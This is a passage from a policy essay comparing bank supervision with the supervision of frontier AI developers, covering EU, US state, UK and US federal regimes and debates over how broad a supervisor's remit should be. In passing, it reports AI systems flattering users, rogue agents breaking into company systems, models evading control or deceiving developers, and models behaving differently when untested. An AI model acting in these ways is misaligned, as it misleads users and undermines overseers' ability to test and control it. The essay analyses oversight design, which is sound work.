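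A legislature could also fund every new duty, so that the supervisor can hire people to do it. For supervisors, this too is mainly a proposal, although British ministries have long had a policy of funding new duties that they impose on English local councils. Funding would address the kind of dilution in the earlier example, where 500 extra hours restored the time for the severe risk. Money helps less if the necessary experts are scarce, as they were in Ireland, or if the legislature underestimates the work.

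Expiry dates would make a legislature or agency reconsider a duty after some years instead of keeping it by default. In 2026 the NRC put conditional expiry dates on one set of its requirements, Morgan Lewis reports, but using them as a general limit on supervisors' duties is still only a proposal. A duty to prevent a rare disaster may seem least necessary after many quiet years and be allowed to lapse. A legislature could reduce this danger by giving expiry dates only to minor duties, though it would have to decide in advance which duties concern severe risks.

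Publishing how examiners divide their time is still a proposal for bank supervisors, but the NRC reports planned and completed inspection hours every quarter. Crowell could challenge the staff's comparison because the figures existed, and outsiders could see which inspections the agency meant to cut. Published hours would show whether a bank supervisor had moved examiners' time from liquidity to paperwork, but not whether examiners used the time well. If leaders treated the figures as targets, examiners might record more hours on liquidity without learning anything new.

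### Bonuses and AI tools

To give examiners more reason to find severe risks, the law professors Todd Henderson and Frederick Tung suggested in 2012 that examiners' pay include a bonus linked to the market price of the bank's shares and debt. Tarullo considers this impractical. Investors cannot price a danger that the bank has hidden, a failure may come years after an examiner has moved on, and it is hard to say which member of a large team deserves the credit or blame.

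Tarullo sees more promise in artificial intelligence. He proposes that a supervisor build its own AI model and give it banks' financial data and communications, confidential examination records and outside analysis. The model would flag anomalies and practices that had preceded trouble elsewhere. Examiners would investigate each warning and record their conclusions, and their superiors would record whether they agreed. At first the warnings would supplement the normal examination programme, and supervisors would rely on them more only after long experience.

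Software that can read every report from every bank could give examiners more time. It might also flag risks that examiners leave out because departing from their checklist could hurt their careers. If a bank later failed, the written record of warnings would show who had dismissed one.

Tarullo calls the idea speculative and expects the early results to be rough. False alarms could take up the time that the software saves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 banks have a hidden, serious weakness, and the model detects nine of them but also flags 5% of the sound banks. Examiners would have about 59 warnings to investigate. At 40 hours each, the investigations would take one person more than a year, and about 50 of them would be false alarms. The investigations are worthwhile if they replace less useful tasks, but harmful if they become another compulsory task.

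Better detection also helps little if nobody acts on it. A model that Fed staff already used had indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and the public record does not explain why nobody followed up.

### Matching the design to the cause

The designs address different causes of dilution, so a supervisor needs to know why attention has fallen before choosing one.

| Design | Cause it addresses | Main weakness | Status |
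|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agencies | Conduct work competes with prudential work | Dangers fall between agencies | In use |
| Severity grades | Minor findings obscure serious ones | Nobody can grade an undiscovered fault | In use for US reactors |
| Size tiers | Small firms take time from large ones | Firms below the line can still be dangerous | In use |
| Reserved staff | Compulsory tasks fill all the hours | Leaders reassign them in emergencies | Proposal; NRC residents are similar |
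| Money with each duty | New work arrives without new staff | Experts may be scarce | Proposal for supervisors |
| Expiry dates | Old duties stay by default | Safety duties lapse in quiet times | Limited use |
| Published hours | Nobody outside sees attention shift | Hours do not measure quality | In use at the NRC; proposal for banks |
| AI tools | Examiners lack time to search widely | False alarms, or no follow-up | Proposal |

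Some of the designs work better together. Tiers are safer if firms below the threshold still get a minimum level of inspection, and reserved staff are harder to reassign if the agency publishes their hours. Other designs conflict, since a separate prudential agency may never see the customer complaints that would make its AI model more useful unless the conduct agency shares them.

None of these measures directly helps when supervisors know about a severe risk but hesitate to act, as they did at SVB. After the 2023 bank failures, Congress's auditors suggested a clearer process for escalating concerns. Tarullo describes one that would name the officials who must review an examiner's request for stronger action and set a deadline for their decision. This would make it easier to identify who was responsible for a delay, but Tarullo doubts that such incremental steps would overcome examiners'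 fear of being overruled.

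## The scope of frontier AI supervision

Legislators and officials have been adding to bank supervisors' remits for generations. The public bodies that watch frontier AI developers are at most about three years old, and most have little power over the companies. Their remits have already changed several times, and some of those changes removed tasks.

### What each regime covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers the widest range of harms. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could do large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. Those that sign its safety chapter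 must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so on 1 January 2027. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

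- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The other regimes in the table rely on developers' voluntary cooperation rather than binding law. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) test models with the companies' consent. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The White House accord is a set of pledges that companies signed in September 2026.

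| Regime | Firms covered | Harms covered | Powers | Who can widen the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Systemic risk, including four named risks | Demand information, test models, order changes or withdrawal, impose fines | The Commission for the threshold and designations; EU legislators for the rest |
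| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk by three routes | Receive reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | State legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Same definition as California | Receive reports, write rules, charge developers for costs; the attorney general can seek penalties | State legislature; the new office for reporting duties |
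| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that cooperate | Serious risks with security implications | Test models and do research | Ministers |
| US CAISSI | Developers that cooperate, and foreign models anyone can obtain | Mainly risks to national security | Test models and write voluntary guidance | Commerce Department and White House |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Failures of control, especially unexpected access to computer systems | None set out in law | The White House and the companies, by agreement |

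The financial threshold in the two state laws relieves small firms of most duties, but it could also exempt a well-funded start-up that trains one of the world's most capable models before selling anything. In New York, the start-up would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework, and it would not face the Act's civil penalties for failing to report, which apply only to large developers.

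The California Legislature's *SB 53* also limits who can add to the state's rules by overriding any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Which bodies supervise

Only the European Commission's AI Office clearly has both the access to internal information and the discretion that supervision requires. The Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how the Office will use them.

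New York's RAISE Act creates part of a supervisor, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send it a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. Outsiders seldom learn about such use, so this is the sort of information Wills wants supervisors to have.

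The office has much less discretion over what to do next. The Act does not let it inspect a developer, delay a release or order a safety measure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and can be fined for breaking it, but the office cannot reject a framework for being too weak. The attorney general would have to sue for the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November the attorney general announced a team for this work.

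California's system consists mainly of reports. According to AGORA's *California SB 53*, developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services and have 15 days to report most incidents. A California Assembly committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

The British and American institutes can learn a great deal from testing a model but cannot make the company change it. Companies sometimes act on the findings anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after the two institutes tested their systems, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute. By May 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 assessments, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to tests before release (SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release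 Government Security Reviews* (2026)).

A presidential order of June 2026 encouraged earlier government access to AI models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the resulting test framework is voluntary and concentrates on models' ability to hack. The government finished it in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

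### The accord's deadlines

At the launch of the accord, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord first set no dates, but at a meeting on 3 December the six companies agreed to several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

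| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Create its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members check whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

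The controls are meant to stop models from reaching computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditors may see as much inside a company as a supervisor would, but the company hires them, and the accord gives them no authority over the company. They also have no deadline for finishing an audit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. The accord would become more like supervision if a government agency later received the audits and could act on them.

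### Changes in Britain and the United States

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its early work covered society-wide effects as well as dangerous capabilities, and in 2024 it described tests of whether models gave people biased career advice. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

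The same announcement added a team that would work with the Home Office to study the use of AI for fraud and child sexual abuse. These crimes do terrible harm, but they are already common. The government had narrowed the range of subjects without limiting the institute to rare catastrophes.

In July 2025 the institute also launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It has studied whether chatbots can change political opinions, and its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI discussed people's use of chatbots for emotional support. The new name evidently did not stop the institute from studying social effects. But outsiders cannot tell from a list of publications whether these projects took researchers away from work on weapons or loss of control.

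The American centre, called CAISSI since autumn 2026, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That standard suits dangers that tests can show today, but it works less well for a loss of control that nobody has yet seen at scale.

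The centre now does a wide range of work, according to NIST's list. It has evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, and agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. It has also written about monitoring AI after release, responding to incidents during training, and measuring how much AI improves people's performance on a task. Some of this work directly concerns severe risks, but the procurement work may have little to do with them.

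The Associated Press report puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if the centre spent all of it on staff at $250,000 each, it could employ only 40 people. The Federal Reserve assigns 15 to 20 people to each of the largest banks, and the same ratio for ten AI developers would require 150 to 200. The centre could easily have too little time for severe risks, but the cause could be its small staff, its list of tasks, or both.

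Politics may be a larger problem. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, a replacement left after a few months, and in August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Officials were then asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought the new arrangement could bring more money and influence. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Removing procurement from the centre's tasks would not address these problems.

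### Changes in Europe

Officials cut the European code's list of systemic risks from six to four during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, included the final four as well as large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies might consider, and civil society groups objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional. Automated AI research remained in the final code as a capability for companies to consider when they assess other risks.

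Besides the four risks named in the final code, a signatory must consider threats to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide whether its model poses any that are systemic. Discrimination can therefore return to a company's assessment, but the company first judges whether it is a systemic risk, and the AI Office would have to challenge that judgement if it disagreed.

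In 2026 European legislators expanded the AI Act's bans and delayed some of its other rules. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, where discrimination is a main concern. The duties will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain products. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026.

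The ban followed an outcry in January over sexualised images that people had made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Congress similarly often added to bank supervisors' duties after a scandal. But widening the AI Act does not necessarily widen the remit of the officials who supervise frontier models, because national authorities enforce many of the Act's bans. If those authorities use their own staff, enforcement takes no time from the AI Office's evaluations of dangerous models.

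Under the Commission's original proposal for the amendment, in November 2025, the Office would oversee AI products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would give one agency a view of both the model and its everyday use, but consumer complaints could take officials' time away from catastrophic risks.

### Changes in the American states

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, covers a similar set of severe harms but relies mainly on disclosure. The California Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower", though the main change was to weaken developers' duties rather than to cover fewer harms.

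New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Amendments signed in March brought it closer to California's law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the New York law still differs on some subjects, including the 72-hour deadline and the new office's rulemaking power.

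The Act lets the office require more reports or publications if these serve safety and transparency and fit the law's purpose. The office can therefore adjust its requirements as it gains experience, without new legislation, but this power could also lead to scope creep. The Department of Financial Services has used broad discretion before, and the National Rifle Association accused its former head of misusing reputational risk. The new power is more limited because it covers only what developers must disclose, and the Act defines the risks.

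Political pressure to do more has come early. In September, when the office got its first full-time employee and the law was more than three months from taking effect, Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would expand the office's powers without shifting its focus to lesser harms. It would serve the Act's original purpose, since a way to shut down a model could limit a catastrophe.

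The Act also adopts one of the protections against dilution proposed for bank supervisors. Large developers must pay the full cost of administering the Act, in shares that the department sets. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers paid equally, each would owe $1.25 million, a small sum for companies with revenue above $500 million. The office could therefore hire more people as its work grows, if it can find experts willing to take the jobs.

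### The case for a narrow remit

Wills wants supervisors to start with the most capable developers and leave other problems to regulators better placed to handle them, partly because expertise is scarce. Few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge the companies that build them, and those companies can pay far more than a government. If an agency's specialists must also answer complaints about chatbots' privacy settings, the agency cannot easily hire others to make up the lost time.

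*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating a company as a whole if, for example, it spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. The paper estimates that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems. It warns that broad coverage could "divert regulators' attention and resources" from the most worrying risks at a time when governments have little technical expertise.

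They mainly criticise the computing threshold, which can miss dangerous models and, over time, catch a growing number of ordinary ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, which outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. The performance of such models depends partly on how much computing they use when they answer, which a threshold based on training does not count.

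Training computation is also hard to define. A company might use one model to write practice material for another, restart a failed training run, or let a model keep learning after release, and a regulator would have to decide which of this work to count. Companies could arrange their training to stay below the threshold. Regulators would then spend time checking these calculations, even if the list of harms they cover never changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this as a dilution of government resources with no matching gain in safety.

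Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending threshold would cover few firms, though it would include a start-up with no revenue. Supervisors could examine everything a covered developer does, including how it protects secrets and guards against sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that a main task of regulation, for now, is to help society understand risks whose nature is still "murky and contested". An agency could not do that well if it looked only for dangers already described.

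Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion in *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on how specific requirements should be. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles for safe frontier AI, oversee closely how developers follow them, and write more detailed rules as knowledge improves. They share Wills's worry that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and add that they could encourage box-ticking. The proposal keeps officials' attention on frontier developers, but it gives officials much discretion, and broad principles such as "unsafe or unsound" are easy to stretch.

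Wills's own proposal shows how a narrow remit could widen. He suggests that supervisors could help decide the order in which new capabilities reach the public, so that "safety-critical institutions" have time to adapt. This might prevent disasters, for instance by letting power companies repair their software before criminals obtain a model that can find its flaws. But to choose the order well, the AI supervisor would need to know how prepared power companies, hospitals and banks were, and would soon be involved in all those industries.

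### The case for a broad remit

People already suffer from AI systems that discriminate or produce abusive images, and a possible future catastrophe does not make these harms less important to the victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material, are already illegal. But these laws may be hard to enforce against thousands of anonymous users, and a change to one model could prevent many of their crimes. An AI supervisor with access to the developer might be the only official able to ask for that change.

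Congress gave bank examiners consumer duties for much the same reason, because they were already inside the banks. New York's AI office could instead leave consumer enforcement to other agencies and share information with them. It is allowed to pass on incident reports and summaries of internal risk, so a consumer regulator could act on a problem that the AI office noticed. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending such reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing takes some staff time, though much less than enforcing consumer law, and each new recipient makes leaks more likely.

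A second argument for breadth is that severe harms may arise in ways nobody listed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Manipulation, economic upheaval and security failures could worsen one another over many years. This scenario is speculative, and it is hard to say what a supervisor should measure to detect it. But the American state laws would exclude it almost by definition, because they only count catastrophes that come from a single incident.

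The state laws also leave out other routes to serious harm, such as a financial crisis set off when several trading systems built on one model all sell at once. The model would not have helped to make a weapon, and it might have stayed under its users' control. New York's Act also excludes losses in share value from its measure of damage. Financial regulators should watch for this danger, but they may not be able to see the flaw in the model that the systems share.

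Small failures can also reveal weaknesses that might later cause a severe one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI explained the next month that its pre-release test results had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had changed how it used feedback from users in training, and it had no test for flattery.

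The episode showed that a change in training could alter a model's behaviour in a way that the developer's tests did not catch, and that managers released the model despite testers' doubts. Both facts matter for more dangerous behaviour, but a supervisor who cared only about weapons and loss of control might have ignored these complaints. As with banks' mortgage files, an added task helps only if someone uses the information. An official who filed a report on flattery under consumer protection would have learned little about catastrophic risk.

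New York's reporting rules leave out many such warnings. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Stanciuc reports that rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems only weeks before the government finished its framework for hacking tests. If a similar break-in hurt nobody and caused less than catastrophic damage, a developer would have to report it in New York only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office could use its rulemaking power to ask for more reports of near misses, which would add to its paperwork but keep its attention on severe harm.

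### Whether one worry displaces another

Some critics make the opposite complaint to Wills's. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. If so, an AI supervisor devoted to catastrophes might also dilute focus, by drawing effort away from people whom AI is already harming.

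Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how worried they were about different dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

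The experiments are good evidence against the idea that hearing about one danger makes the public forget another. They are much weaker evidence about supervisors, who have to divide a limited budget and staff time between risks, whereas the participants could worry more about two dangers at once. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and years of public debate could have a different effect.

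If voters care more about immediate harms, as one of Hoes and Gilardi's results suggests, politicians have a reason to make any AI supervisor they create responsible for those harms, whatever its founding purpose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study this, but it fits how American bank supervisors acquired many of their consumer duties in calm years. A narrow AI remit may be hardest to keep if the supervisor succeeds and no catastrophe occurs.

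### How far banking is a guide

Much of the evidence about dilution comes from agencies that supervise thousands of firms, whereas a frontier AI supervisor might have ten. It would have little need to take time from small firms to watch large ones, and could keep a permanent team at each developer if the government funded it. Dilution would have to come from new subjects, more paperwork on existing ones, or a threshold that covered many more firms.

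Supervising a small group of firms also makes comparison harder. Bank supervisors can compare one bank with dozens of others, and researchers can compare hundreds that gained or lost supervision. If ten AI developers use similar methods, all of them may overlook the same danger, and supervisors would have no ordinary firm to compare them with. Economists also could not repeat the studies of supervisors' hours, because they would have too few companies and, so far, no AI catastrophes to study.

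AI supervisors also lack an accepted equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. The ratio is an imperfect measure of how much a bank can lose before it fails, but supervisors and banks agree on its purpose. Tests can show whether an AI model answers questions about viruses or breaks into a practice network, but experts still disagree about what such results imply about the chance of disaster, and a model may behave differently when it is not being tested.

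The recent American limits on bank supervision would be hard to apply to frontier AI. The Federal Reserve's principles require examiners to estimate the probability of significant harm, and they can start from bond prices or likely deposit withdrawals. An AI supervisor might be unable to show a significant probability that a model would escape control until it had done so. The nuclear regulator's colour ratings would be even harder to copy because they depend on calculated accident risks.

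Banks and AI developers also differ in whom their recklessness harms first. A reckless bank usually loses its shareholders' money before it harms anyone else, so investors and uninsured depositors sometimes notice trouble before supervisors do. An AI developer could release a model that helps somebody make a weapon while its revenue was still rising. Investors would get no warning from its share price, and its owners would have less reason to prevent the harm than a bank's owners have to prevent their own losses.

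Other parts of the analogy hold because they depend on how public agencies work. Officials in any field follow the priorities their superiors can check, and politicians respond to the latest scandal. In 2026, American policy concentrated on hacking after AI agents broke into companies, and European legislators banned nudification apps after the Grok affair. Both responses were reasonable, but the next severe harm may not resemble either problem, just as banks' losses on commercial property in 2008 did not resemble the mis-selling scandals that had occupied the FSA.

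### When a closed list causes neglect

The usual remedy for scope creep is a short list of severe risks. In AI, such a list could itself cause supervisors to neglect severe risks, because nobody knows whether it is complete. Adapting the earlier worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose severe AI risks would cause an expected loss of $200 million if nobody worked on them, and a supervisor has 1,000 hours. Part of this loss comes from risks on the list and the rest from risks nobody has named. Spending h hours on either part multiplies its expected loss by e^(−h/400).

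| Share of danger outside the list | Best division of hours (list / open search) | Expected loss with that division | Expected loss if all hours go to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 / 0 | $26 million | $26 million |
| 20% | 777 / 223 | $46 million | $53 million |
| 40% | 581 / 419 | $56 million | $90 million |

In this example, a closed list is best if less than about 8% of the danger lies outside it. Above that, the supervisor should keep some hours for an open search. These figures assume that an hour of searching does as much good as an hour on a known risk, which is optimistic. If searching takes twice as many hours to achieve the same reduction, it lowers the loss only from $53 million to $52 million when 20% of the danger is unlisted, but from $90 million to $75 million when 40% is.

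The disagreement between supporters of closed and open lists therefore depends on how much severe danger lies outside the present lists and how well officials can find it. Nobody has measured either, but the history of the lists suggests that the danger outside them is not negligible. In the eight months between the European code's first draft and its final version, its drafters changed their minds about whether to name two of the original six risks.

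A law could limit a supervisor's remit to harms above a certain size but leave it open as to how a model might cause them. That would exclude most consumer complaints unless they revealed a weakness that could do severe damage. It would include the financial crisis in the earlier example, which New York's definition leaves out. The European code comes close to this, with four named risks and a duty to look for others, although the AI Act's concept of systemic risk extends beyond catastrophes.

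This approach has the same weakness as Tarullo's test for banks, since a determined official could usually explain how a small problem might lead to a large one. An AI supervisor could reduce this weakness by writing down how it suspects a problem could lead to severe harm before opening an inquiry, and closing the inquiry if the evidence did not support that explanation. From January 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. If the office also published how many inquiries it began outside the Act's three routes, and what it found, legislators would have some evidence on whether their list was too short.
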